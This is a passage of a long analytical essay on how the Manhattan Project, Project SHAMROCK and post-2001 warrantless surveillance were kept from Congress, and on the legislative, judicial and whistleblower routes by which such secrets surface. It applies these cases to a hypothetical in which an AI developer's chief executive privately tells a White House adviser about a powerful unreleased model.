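Stimson mentioned the project to Truman on the evening Truman became president. He and Groves gave Truman the first full briefing on 25 April, bringing a three-page memorandum on what the bomb might mean for the world and Groves's 23-page report on the project. The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. In *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new information in that time. Groves was relieved that Truman, who had once wanted to investigate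 the project's spending, showed no concern about it.

The section on Congress in Groves's report named the seven legislators who knew about the project. It described other members as "most cooperative" in accepting that the War Department could not answer questions they had passed on from citizens. That may have been narrowly accurate, but two months earlier Groves had sat in Taber's office while Engel threatened an investigation. A new president would not have guessed from the description that Patterson had warned of growing restlessness, or that Congress had begun to push back.

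### What was visible and who found out

The project's purpose and total cost were secret, but much of the rest was visible. The Tennessee site covered 59,000 acres, and about 78,000 people lived in its new town and the nearby construction camps. The plutonium site near Pasco covered 430,000 acres, and the Army had to move people off the land and defend the purchases in court. Censors let local newspapers report this, because complete silence would have attracted more attention. Workers and their families told their representatives about the expensive housing and the secrecy. Engel and Truman therefore asked about waste, because they knew about the construction but not its purpose.

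Seven Indian scientists touring the United States in early 1945 asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. When alarmed security officers looked for a leak, the scientists said they had deduced what the Americans were doing, as any technical person could.

| Who learned about the project | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Vice President Wallace | July 1941 | That scientists were discussing a possible bomb |
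| Soviet officials in San Francisco | By early 1943 | Data from the project's laboratory at Berkeley |
| The British government | Under a formal agreement from August 1943 | Much of the science, though not necessarily the details of production |
| Three House leaders | February 1944 | The purpose, the cost and the likely power of the bomb |
| Four senators | June 1944 | The same |
| A House subcommittee on supplementary funds | February 1945 | That a secret project had cost $1.2 billion |
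| President Truman | April 1945 | The whole programme, including when a bomb would be ready |
| Five members of the House Appropriations Committee | May 1945 | What the Tennessee site looked like |
| The rest of Congress, and the public | August 1945 | That the United States had built and used an atomic bomb |

The August 1943 agreement also barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb against a third country without each other's consent. This gave the British prime minister a veto over its use six months before the Speaker of the House learned of the project.

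Soviet agents learned even more about the project. *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013) notes that one of Groves's goals was to keep the Soviet Union from learning about the bomb. Yet communists at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet vice consul a year before the meeting in Rayburn's office. In 1944 a Soviet engineer obtained technical information from the laboratory in Chicago. The most valuable material came from Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee on the British team there, passed on a substantial part of what he had learned, and the Army discovered the espionage at Los Alamos only after the war. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 still thought they had prevented any serious loss.

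Groves could not safely have told all 531 members of Congress. His officers found no German or Japanese spies in the project, so a debate on the House floor could have revealed its existence to both governments. But the spies who did the damage worked in the laboratories and gave the Soviet Union technical details that no member of Congress needed. Telling one more subcommittee what the money was for would have given the Soviets very little that they didn't already have.

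### The law that Congress passed afterwards

Even the legislators who knew about the project left few records of what they did, and Edmondson found that they seemed to have worked hard to keep it out of their papers. According to the archive's summary of *The Legislative History of the Atomic Bomb Development* (Thomas, 1944), Senator Thomas had to ask Groves for the bomb's legislative history so that he could place an account in the Congressional Library. He promised to ask nothing about the bomb itself. The archive dates the letter to June 1944, but the request reads more like one from after the war.

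In October 1945 Truman urged Congress to quickly pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a powerful new commission. Many of the project's scientists thought the bill would keep research under military control. They particularly disliked its penalties for security breaches, up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Their campaign slowed the bill, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a procedural manoeuvre, according to *The May-Johnson Bill*.

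The Senate meanwhile set up its own committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut. When Groves testified to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 28 November, the physicist Edward Condon was there as its scientific adviser. Condon had left Los Alamos after about a month because he could not accept Groves's restrictions on sharing information. Legislators who had relied on the War Department to tell them about the bomb now had their own expert, who was unlikely to be in awe of Groves.

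The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each house, no more than five of each nine from the same party. The commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The committee could issue subpoenas and hire staff, and bills on atomic energy went to it.

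The word "currently" meant that officials could no longer wait until they needed money before informing legislators, as they had in 1944. The committee was also permanent, so its eighteen members had a right to information that did not depend on a president choosing to include them. But the same act imposed the strict secrecy on nuclear weapons information that still applies today, and everyone else faced tighter restrictions than before the war.

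### How far the comparison holds

The Manhattan Project was a state programme in a declared war, and an elected president decided who would hear about it. In the hypothetical, a company owns the model and its chief executive decides whom to tell. This difference matters most for funding. Stimson went to Rayburn because he needed $600 million that only Congress could grant, but a developer with willing investors can keep building better models for years without asking Congress for anything.

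A senator who visited a developer's data centre would also have less reason for suspicion than Truman had about the plutonium plant near Pasco. A data centre is just as visible, but it looks much the same whether the model inside answers customers' emails or does AI research.

In other ways the wartime secret was easier to keep. Members of Congress accepted "military security" as an answer because the country was at war. Editors agreed not to mention uranium or atomic energy, and the Army's security officers watched employees closely. The companies that ran the plants, such as DuPont and Union Carbide, knew far more about them than most legislators did, but they could not simply call a senator, as the chief executive in the hypothetical can. He therefore has less excuse than they had for leaving Congress out, unless he has since signed an agreement with the government that forbids him to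 tell Congress.

The seven legislators could have questioned the project on behalf of Congress, but at the first meeting the House leaders promised to help hide it, and the senators then promised to prevent public discussion. When Engel became difficult, Stimson looked to the House leadership for help calming him. If the chief executive briefed the Gang of Eight on either kind of secret on condition that they kept quiet, they too might find themselves deflecting their colleagues' questions. It would then be misleading to say that Congress could check what he was doing, even though he had told its leaders.

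Engel got further than Truman because he could threaten funding that the War Department needed by that Wednesday. Congress has less power over a private developer, but an agency that knows the developer's secret still needs money every year. A senator who suspected that the Pentagon knew about the model could likewise threaten the Pentagon's budget, even if the company ignored her letters.

The change of vice presidents points to a weakness in telling one trusted person. Wallace's knowledge did not pass to Truman with the office, and the adviser's knowledge might not pass to his replacement. Truman at least had Stimson and Groves, who ran the project for the government and had strong reason to brief a new president. If the adviser resigned, no official would be responsible for briefing his successor, who might hear about the model only if the chief executive asked for another half-hour meeting.

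## Companies that worked secretly with one agency

After the Second World War, telegraph companies gave the Army copies of their customers' telegrams. They had no contract to do this, and their own lawyers advised against it. They were independent and could have refused, unlike Crypto AG, which two intelligence services secretly owned. For thirty years, they and one agency kept the arrangement secret from nearly everyone else in government. American telephone companies did something similar for the NSA from 2001. Both cases are closer to the hypothetical than the Manhattan Project is, because private executives chose to work with one part of the state while other parts didn't know. In the Manhattan Project, DuPont and Union Carbide built the bomb plants under government contracts.

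### Thirty years of telegrams

During the Second World War, military censors could see every international telegram entering or leaving the United States. On 18 August 1945, four days after Japan surrendered, the Army sent two men to New York to keep some of this access. They asked ITT, RCA and Western Union, which carried most of the traffic, for copies of foreign governments' messages. The Communications Act of 1934 prohibited telegraph companies from divulging messages except in a few circumstances, such as in response to a court's subpoena.

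The fullest account of what became Project SHAMROCK is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, part of the Senate Church Committee's 1976 report. An ITT official "very definitely and finally refused" the Army's request. A Western Union vice president agreed, unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The Army's representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president agreed on the same condition as Western Union, while RCA's president wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

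The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The executives also feared that the communications workers' union, which had reported them for minor violations, would expose a major one. But by 9 October all three companies were cooperating. The committee found no document showing that Attorney General Tom Clark had given the assurance the companies had asked for.

In 1947 the companies demanded assurances from the president, the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense. On 16 December, Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he was speaking for President Truman, told ITT and RCA that they would not face federal prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors.

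The following June, Forrestal's office tried to make the arrangement legal by getting Congress to amend the 1934 act. Officials confidentially told the chairmen of the Senate and House Judiciary Committees about the companies' position. The Senate committee approved the amendment in a closed session, though not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the floor. Forrestal's representative told him that the department did not want "an airing of the whole matter", and the amendment went no further. The department gave up the companies' best legal protection to keep the arrangement secret. Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, repeated the assurances in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked for them again.

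The companies had reason to know that a promise from one administration was worth little. In the 1920s, Western Union and another company had supplied diplomatic telegrams to a secret codebreaking office called the Black Chamber. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' report *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*, Henry Stimson learned of the office when he became Secretary of State in 1929 and closed it. The office's director, Herbert Yardley, lost his job and wrote a bestseller about the codes he had broken. He left the companies out of the book, but he told his publisher in a letter that their presidents had consented.

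SHAMROCK grew well beyond collecting foreign governments' messages. The NSA inherited the project in 1952. RCA and ITT gave it nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union was more selective. In the 1960s RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape, which the NSA could search electronically for names. Some of the names belonged to Americans in the antiwar and civil rights movements whom other agencies had put on a "watch list". In the project's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

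The companies apparently never knew that the NSA was picking out Americans' telegrams, and no one at any of them remembered asking. The few executives who knew about the arrangement had inherited it and assumed it was valid. In 1968 managers at Western Union's former international business found a microfilm machine in their transmission room and asked the NSA courier about it. He said he was from the Department of Defense and did not know what happened to the film.

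Knowledge of the project had faded inside the government too. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known of it. By then, the companies were relying on the word of Truman, who had left office in 1953.

### How the Senate exposed SHAMROCK

In *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Britt Snider recalls having few leads as a 30-year-old lawyer on the committee's staff. The NSA retirees he interviewed complained mainly about parking spaces. Then in May 1975 the committee received a roughly 800-page CIA compilation of past abuses, which mentioned an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. The Secretary of Defense ended SHAMROCK, the telegram program, the same month.

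When Snider asked about the office, the NSA didn't answer for weeks, then offered to brief only Church and the committee's senior Republican. It became more forthcoming after *The New York Times* published part of the story in August. Tordella told Snider most of the rest in September, but he worried that the companies, which he thought had acted out of patriotism, might now face lawsuits.

Snider recommended leaving out the companies' names. The committee's chief counsel disagreed, because the companies had owed their customers privacy. President Ford telephoned members to object, and Attorney General Edward Levi appealed to them in person. The committee voted to publish anyway, largely along party lines, as Snider remembers it. On 6 November, Church read out the report, names included.

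A House subcommittee under Bella Abzug went directly to the companies instead of through the NSA. President Ford claimed executive privilege, which presidents use to withhold their own officials' papers and testimony from Congress. The NSA and FBI employees whom Abzug had called obeyed him and refused to testify. Ford could not order the companies to stay silent, so Levi asked Western Union International and RCA to honour the claim. Western Union International's executive vice president still testified in March 1976 and handed over an eight-year-old list of NSA targets. RCA also testified.

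Customers sued the companies in the following weeks. Snider, who later became the CIA's inspector general, concluded that the exposure had not ended cooperation between companies and intelligence agencies. Lawyers became more involved, and officials put agreements in writing. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a special court to approve secret surveillance. The act protected a telephone company from lawsuits if it had a court order, or a written certification from the Attorney General that the law did not require one.

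### The president's programme

A few days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House asked NSA director Michael Hayden what more he could do with greater authority. On 4 October President Bush authorised the agency to intercept certain international communications without the court orders that the 1978 act required, and to collect records of calls and internet traffic. He renewed the authorisation about every 45 days until early 2007. For each renewal, intelligence officials wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, which the analysts who worked on it came to call a "scary memo". A Justice Department lawyer reviewed the assessment, and the Attorney General certified that the authorisation was legal.

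The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, describes how few lawyers took part. John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinions supporting the programme. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, did not know about it. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme, and the White House refused his request to tell his deputy and his chief of staff. For more than a year and a half, the only people in the department who knew, outside the FBI, were Ashcroft, Yoo and one intelligence lawyer. A declassified timeline by the NSA Inspector General shows that the NSA, which ran the programme, also had trouble getting the legal opinions. In December 2003 its inspector general asked the vice president's counsel for them and was told that Hayden,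 the NSA's director, would have to make the request.

Officials told only the presiding judge of the surveillance court about the programme. That was Royce Lamberth from January 2002, and then Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who succeeded him that May. They did not tell the other judges until January 2006. Officials let Kollar-Kotelly read a short legal memorandum but not keep it. The government had not brought a case about the programme, so neither judge ruled on whether it was legal. Some members of Congress were briefed, and one of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president about his doubts. Hayden later said that he had pressed the White House to inform all three branches from the start. If so, the agency that received the companies' help was more willing than the president's staff to tell the other branches about it.

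The public knows more about the companies because Edward Snowden leaked a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which *The Guardian* published in 2013. The writer Julian Sanchez thought it gave a far more complete picture than the 2009 report. According to the draft, two companies offered help before Bush signed anything. One had noticed odd calling patterns around the attacks and offered its records, but the NSA had no authority to accept them and suggested the company contact the FBI.

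Between October 2001 and December 2006, the NSA wrote 147 letters asking companies for assistance. The early ones assured the companies that the president had authorised the work and that the Attorney General agreed it was legal. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told investigators it was important for the companies to know this. He added that the Attorney General's approval would be politically useful if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the programme.

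The NSA Inspector General identified the companies only by letter:

| Company | Letters received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | Agreed in October 2001; supplied calls, emails and records |
| B | 44 | The same |
| C | 46 | Agreed in October 2001; in 2003 asked the Attorney General for a written opinion and an order to comply |
| D, an internet provider | 11 | Gave minimal help, ending in 2003 |
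| E | 2 | Its chief executive agreed in February 2002, but its general counsel later declined |
| F, an internet provider | 0 | Asked for a letter from the Attorney General; never took part because of possible liability |
| G | 0 | Its general counsel wanted advice from an outside lawyer, so the NSA dropped the company |

The NSA kept Company D's letters because nobody at the company had the clearance to store them, so the company could not easily have shown a judge what the government had promised it. The NSA dropped Company G because it thought the company's help wasn't worth the risk of telling another lawyer. The need for secrecy also determined which companies took part, and worked against those that wanted independent advice.

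### March 2004

In late 2003 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and his colleague Patrick Philbin reviewed Yoo's opinions. Yoo had argued that Congress had not clearly meant the 1978 act to restrict the president in this area. But he had not mentioned that the act allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit. He had also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

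James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed with them and refused to certify the programme while Ashcroft was in hospital. On the evening of 10 March, after a meeting with the Gang of Eight, Bush sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature. Comey got there before them, and they left after Ashcroft told them that Comey was the acting attorney general. The next morning Bush renewed the programme with Gonzales's certification instead.

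Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller all drafted letters of resignation. On 12 March Comey and Mueller spoke to Bush, and Comey thought Bush had not heard all of the department's objections. Five days later Bush decided to stop the activities that the department's lawyers could not defend, mainly the bulk collection of records about internet traffic. The NSA stopped the collection on 26 March.

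On 12 March the NSA had sent the companies their usual letters, except that these named the president's counsel as the person who had found the programme legal. A careful reader at a company might have noticed the change, but would not have known that the Justice Department had refused to sign. Companies A and B apparently went on supplying internet records for another two weeks. The earlier letters had also been less reliable than they looked. Ashcroft wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying the programme while misunderstanding what some of it involved. The letters' legal assurances depended on the signer understanding the facts, which the companies had no way to check.

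### Qwest's refusal

In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that Qwest, a large telephone company in the western states, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until June 2002, said that Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process for the request. According to the lawyer, Nacchio declined after learning that it had none and did not want to go to the surveillance court. While defending himself against insider trading charges, Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by withholding a contract. No court tested that claim, and a jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007.

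Company E may well be Qwest. The NSA wanted Company E's call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, which was in Qwest's territory. Company E's chief executive agreed to the request on 11 February 2002, when Nacchio still ran Qwest, and the company sent a written plan a week later. Talks continued into 2003 before the general counsel decided against providing the records. If Company E was Qwest, either Nacchio's refusal was less firm than his lawyer suggested, or he had accepted a narrow request for the Olympics after rejecting a broader one.

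The NSA told companies that taking part was voluntary, and several refused. This did not stop the programme, because A, B and C together gave the agency most of what it wanted.

### Lawsuits and immunity

*The New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005. Customers filed about 40 lawsuits, many of them against telephone companies. In January 2006 the Attorney General finally sent A, B and C the certification described in the 1978 act. One provider told the NSA that it would rather be compelled to supply call records than supply them on the president's word. In May the surveillance court issued an order that gave the agency essentially the same access.

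The companies then asked Congress for protection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007) concluded that they had acted in good faith, partly because of the regular letters and partly because of the fear that followed the attacks. The committee approved its bill, which included immunity, by 13 votes to 2, according to the Congressional Record's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2008). The Congressional Research Service recorded that the Senate passed retroactive immunity in February 2008 and the House passed a different bill the next month. The House accepted immunity in June, and Bush signed the FISA Amendments Act on 10 July.

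Under the act, a judge had to dismiss a lawsuit if the Attorney General certified that the company had received a written request stating that the activity was lawful and authorised by the president. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but did not have to decide whether the programme had been legal. A company that had never helped could also have its case dismissed, and the judge did not have to reveal publicly which reason applied. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the suits against the companies in 2009, and the appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

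Executives could draw two lessons from this. The cautious one is that officials can promise only what they control. Forrestal could speak for federal prosecutors while his administration lasted, but he could not stop customers from suing or a later Senate from naming the companies. The more comfortable lesson is that a large company that helps during an emergency, and keeps the letters, can expect Congress to protect it. Congress did so in 2008, but only after more than two years of litigation and a fight between the two houses. That protection also depended on the goodwill of Congress, which the president had mostly left out.

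### Michaels's argument and a reply

The law professor Jon Michaels criticised partnerships like these in *All the President's Spies* (2008). Companies hold a great deal of information about people, and many of the rules that limit government searches do not apply to them. An official who asks for help informally leaves no warrant application for a judge to read and perhaps no contract for a congressional committee to find. Michaels argued that the executive used such arrangements to avoid the courts and Congress. His examples included FedEx, which had opened its databases to officials and had its own police on a regional terrorism task force. *Many Deaths of Privacy* (2009) treats the FedEx story as typical and quotes the scholars Birnhack and Elkin-Koren, who had called such alliances an invisible "handshake". Michaels wanted to turn companies into a check on the executive by giving them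 reasons to insist on formal requests that someone else could review.

A defender of the partnerships could answer that companies had such reasons already. Company C demanded an order from the Attorney General, and another provider's worries led to a court order. It would also be odd to require a warrant before a company could report something suspicious it noticed in its own records. Most importantly, when officials went to the surveillance court, it approved nearly everything they had been doing. Even the internet collection that the Justice Department could not defend in March 2004 resumed that July under a court order, with limits on who could see the data. On this view, working informally saved time but did not get the president anything the other branches would have refused.

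The history of the telephone records weakens this reply. The most important approval for the collection came from the surveillance court, which ruled in secret after hearing only from the government. Hardly anyone could read or challenge its decisions. After Snowden made the collection public, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise it, and Congress ended it in that form a few weeks later. So Michaels was right that the executive gained something by avoiding outsiders, but formal requests alone would not have fixed the problem.

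Secrecy also had drawbacks for the agencies themselves. CIA officials told their inspector general that too few working-level analysts knew of the programme to make full use of it. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the programme had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

### Where an AI developer's position differs

ITT and Company A gave the government other people's messages and records, but the chief executive in the hypothetical told the adviser about his own company's model. No law like the 1934 act forbids that, and no customer could sue over it, so the company would have little reason to ask for written assurances. The assurances of 1947 and the 147 letters exist because executives feared being sued or prosecuted, and investigators relied heavily on such papers. Without that fear, a half-hour conversation might leave no written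 record for investigators to find.

The telegraph companies knew less than the NSA about what happened to their tapes, but an AI developer normally knows more about its model than any official does. If officials used the model on the company's servers, the company could log their requests, and its executives could hardly claim ignorance as the telegraph executives did. They would no longer see how officials used the model if it ran on a classified government network or if they had handed over the weights.

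An AI developer could also have more bargaining power than Companies E, F and G had. The NSA could manage without them because other companies carried similar traffic. An agency that wanted the only model able to do most AI research would have no other supplier, at least for a while. The developer could make it a condition of access that the agency also inform a congressional committee, and a director with Hayden's stated views might welcome a reason to do so.

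Some AI disclosures would resemble SHAMROCK much more closely. A developer that gave an agency its users' chatbot conversations would be handing over other people's messages, as ITT did. The 1986 Stored Communications Act restricts what many online services may divulge about their users, so the developer's lawyers would probably object, and the chief executive would ask a cabinet secretary for assurances, as in SHAMROCK.

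## How legislators and courts find out what they were not told

Several laws require the executive to tell Congress about intelligence work without being asked. After the Church Committee's investigation, each house created a permanent intelligence committee. A 1980 law required the executive to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", a phrase from the 1946 atomic energy act. The current rules are in sections 3091 to 3093 of title 50 of the US Code.

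Section 3091 makes the president responsible for keeping the committees informed of intelligence activities, including significant ones that are still being planned. Section 3092 puts a similar duty on agency heads, who must also hand over material about intelligence activities when either committee asks for it. They must do this with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". An agency could use this qualification to delay a report or make it vaguer, although under section 3091 nothing in the act lets officials withhold information from the committees just because it is classified.

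Section 3093 covers covert actions, meaning attempts to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's part in them. The president must approve each one in writing and report it to both committees, normally before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances he can report it only to the Gang of Eight, but he must then tell the other committee members that he has done so and describe the action in general terms. After 180 days he must let them all see the written approval or explain why they can't. In Pozen's terms, these rules are meant to keep the secret shallow for the other members.

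The law sets no penalty for ignoring these duties. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and, in the same document, directed the head of the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

### Whether an unreleased model is an intelligence activity

Suppose the company in the hypothetical had told the NSA, rather than the adviser, about its model. The NSA would have to inform the committees only if the disclosure involved an "intelligence activity", a term the statute does not fully define.

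There is a reasonable case that an NSA test of a model's hacking ability is an "intelligence activity", which the law requires agencies to report to Congress's intelligence committees. Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that sets out what each intelligence agency may do, uses the term for everything the agencies are authorised to do under it. For the NSA, that includes protecting the government's secret networks as well as intercepting foreign messages. A model that broke into nine practice networks out of ten would also affect what the NSA could collect abroad. Officials would soon be planning to use it, and the reporting requirement covers planned activities if they are significant.

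On the other side, agencies learn about new products all the time, and the committees would be overwhelmed if every software company's demonstration had to be reported to them. Executive Order 14409 treats testing frontier models as cybersecurity work and gives part of it to the Treasury. The Commerce Department's testing centre does not gather intelligence. The national security adviser could also argue that listening to a chief executive for half an hour is not an activity.

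Whether an agency must tell the congressional intelligence committees about a model probably depends on what the agency does with it. If the NSA used Mythos Preview against foreign networks in 2026, it had to tell the committees. If it had only heard a description of the model, it probably didn't have to, unless a committee asked. The Pentagon must also notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of sensitive cyber operations, but that requirement likewise doesn't cover what the military merely knows about a model.

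Whichever reading is right, telling only the Gang of Eight would not satisfy the statute, because that exception is for covert actions and testing an American company's model at home is not one. President Bush limited many briefings on the 2001 surveillance programme to roughly this group. In January 2006 Alfred Cumming, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, concluded that this appeared inconsistent with the law if the programme counted as intelligence collection.

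### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On 17 July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney and intelligence officials discussed the surveillance programme with the four senior members of the intelligence committees. Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, that the security restrictions prevented him from consulting staff or counsel, and that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy in the committee's secure rooms as a record. He released the letter in December 2005, after *The New York Times* revealed part of the programme.

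Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, had attended the same briefings and remembered Rockefeller supporting the programme. He said that senators had significant tools for influencing the executive, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools."

Roberts was partly right, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on this when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But a speech by Rockefeller questioning the programme's legality would have exposed the whole programme, and the Senate could have punished him for it. Proposing a limit on the NSA's budget would have required him to explain the reason to colleagues he was not allowed to tell about the programme.

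Later events also support Rockefeller's complaint about having no lawyer. Within months, Goldsmith and Philbin at the Justice Department found serious faults in Yoo's opinions. They could read the opinions and knew the law, while Rockefeller had only what Cheney and the intelligence officials chose to tell him.

A senator who heard about the hypothetical model on the same terms would have similar trouble. A result of nine networks out of ten sounds alarming, but a security engineer would want to know whether the practice networks had the defences of a real bank. If the senator couldn't bring an engineer or describe the result to one, she might never learn to ask this.

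### What a company owes Congress

A company generally has no duty to volunteer to Congress what its products can do. The federal false-statements law sets a prison term of up to five years for hiding a material fact from the government by a trick or scheme, but courts look for a specific duty to disclose that fact. In 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, an official who had left out facts when he asked his agency's ethics office about a golf trip with a lobbyist, because no rule had required him to supply them. A chief executive who never mentions a model to Congress therefore probably does not violate this law.

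Lying is riskier, though how risky depends on the setting. The same law covers false statements whether or not the speaker is under oath, but for statements to Congress it applies mainly to official paperwork and to investigations or reviews that a committee has authorised. A chief executive who falsely told a senator over dinner that his company had nothing new might escape prosecution, but he could go to prison for saying the same thing to a committee's investigators.

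Defying a valid congressional subpoena is contempt of Congress, a crime punishable by one to twelve months in jail. The full House or Senate votes whether to refer the case to the Justice Department, which then decides whether to prosecute. The department may be reluctant to do so if the president's staff are helping to keep the secret.

The Senate can also sue to enforce a subpoena against a private company. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified advertising site Backpage. When he refused to produce many of the documents, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court, and in August 2016 a federal judge ordered him to comply. The statute that allows such lawsuits does not cover officials who refuse on the basis of a government privilege, so the Senate could use it against the chief executive in the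 hypothetical but probably not against the adviser. Even with a unanimous vote, getting the order took ten months, and a developer could train and release several models in that time.

### Hearings and the budget

Members of the minority party usually can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena on their own. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, therefore had to ask its Republican chairman to hold an additional hearing on AI policy with Bessent and Lutnick. She wrote in a letter of 8 June that the committee needed to hear directly from administration officials (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

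A 1928 law gives the minority slightly more power. Any seven members of the main House oversight committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, can require an executive agency to provide information within the committee's remit. But courts have never settled whether members can enforce the law when an agency refuses.

A hearing can also fail even when the questioner knows the answer. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and then "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew this was wrong, but he couldn't correct Clapper in public because the facts were classified. The public found out three months later because Edward Snowden leaked documents about the collection of telephone records. The Justice Department never charged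 Clapper.

Congress's control of spending works best on programmes that its members have heard of. In his letter, Rockefeller compared the NSA's activities to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project for searching large databases for signs of terrorism. Newspapers had written about the project since late 2002. Congress demanded a report on it early in 2003 and cut off its funding that autumn. But the same law let some of the tools continue under a classified annex that most members never read, and parts of the project moved to other agencies.

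In 1945, Engel threatened to cut the War Department's funds after noticing a very large construction site. Congress could cut the National Security Council's funds too, but a meeting between a chief executive and an adviser has no budget line of its own and leaves no comparable physical sign for legislators to notice.

### Lawsuits and secret evidence

A court can learn about a secret only if somebody sues, and the person suing must show a concrete injury. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law by Amnesty International and others, because they could not show that the NSA had intercepted their messages or was about to. Four months later the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had represented them, sued over a different programme, the collection of telephone records. This time it could show an injury, because it was a Verizon customer and Snowden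 had leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' records. The ACLU won the 2015 ruling that the law did not authorise the collection.

The half-hour meeting in the hypothetical has no obvious injured party. A competitor might claim that the White House had favoured the company, but would first have to know about the meeting.

Even a plaintiff with a clear injury may lose the evidence to the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government keep information out of court if there is a reasonable danger that revealing it would harm national security. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim, and the judge decides whether to accept it. If the case can't go on without the secret, the judge may dismiss it. The government can also raise the privilege in a lawsuit between private parties. For example, if a shareholder sued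 the company for hiding the model, the government could ask the judge to exclude the evidence.

The leading case shows why judges might want to read the evidence themselves. In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without looking at the report. A daughter of one of the victims found a copy in 2000. It described serious maintenance failures and revealed almost nothing about the equipment.

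Anyone can request records under freedom-of-information law and sue if an agency refuses, without having to show an injury. But the request must describe the records well enough for officials to find them. An agency can also give what lawyers call a Glomar response, refusing to say whether the records exist, if confirming or denying that they exist would reveal something it may keep secret.

### People who come forward

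The tools described so far usually work only if someone already suspects the secret. A committee has to specify in a subpoena what it wants and from whom, a person requesting records has to describe them, and a plaintiff has to explain who did what. A committee could instead ask every large developer whether it has told officials about an unreleased model. A developer that had done so would reveal the secret by answering honestly and could commit a crime by answering falsely. But GPDel's experience in Switzerland shows that a general question can get an accurate answer that is too general to uncover the secret.

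Whistleblowers can disclose information without being asked. In January 2006, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He brought company documents about a locked room in San Francisco where, he said, AT&T was sending copies of internet traffic to the NSA. The group used the documents in a lawsuit against AT&T. The government invoked the state-secrets privilege, but the judge let the case continue, partly because officials and the company had already disclosed so much about their cooperation. Congress later ended the case by giving telephone companies immunity.

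Klein worked for the company rather than the agency. An AI developer's engineers would be in a similar position and would know more about the model than he knew about what happened inside the room. Their confidentiality agreements may be strict, but classification wouldn't restrict what they learned from their own work.

Officials can report through formal channels, though these have gaps. Employees of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, then told the House Intelligence Committee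 that a complaint existed, without saying what was in it. On that basis the chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena, and the committee released the complaint less than three weeks after Atkinson's letter.

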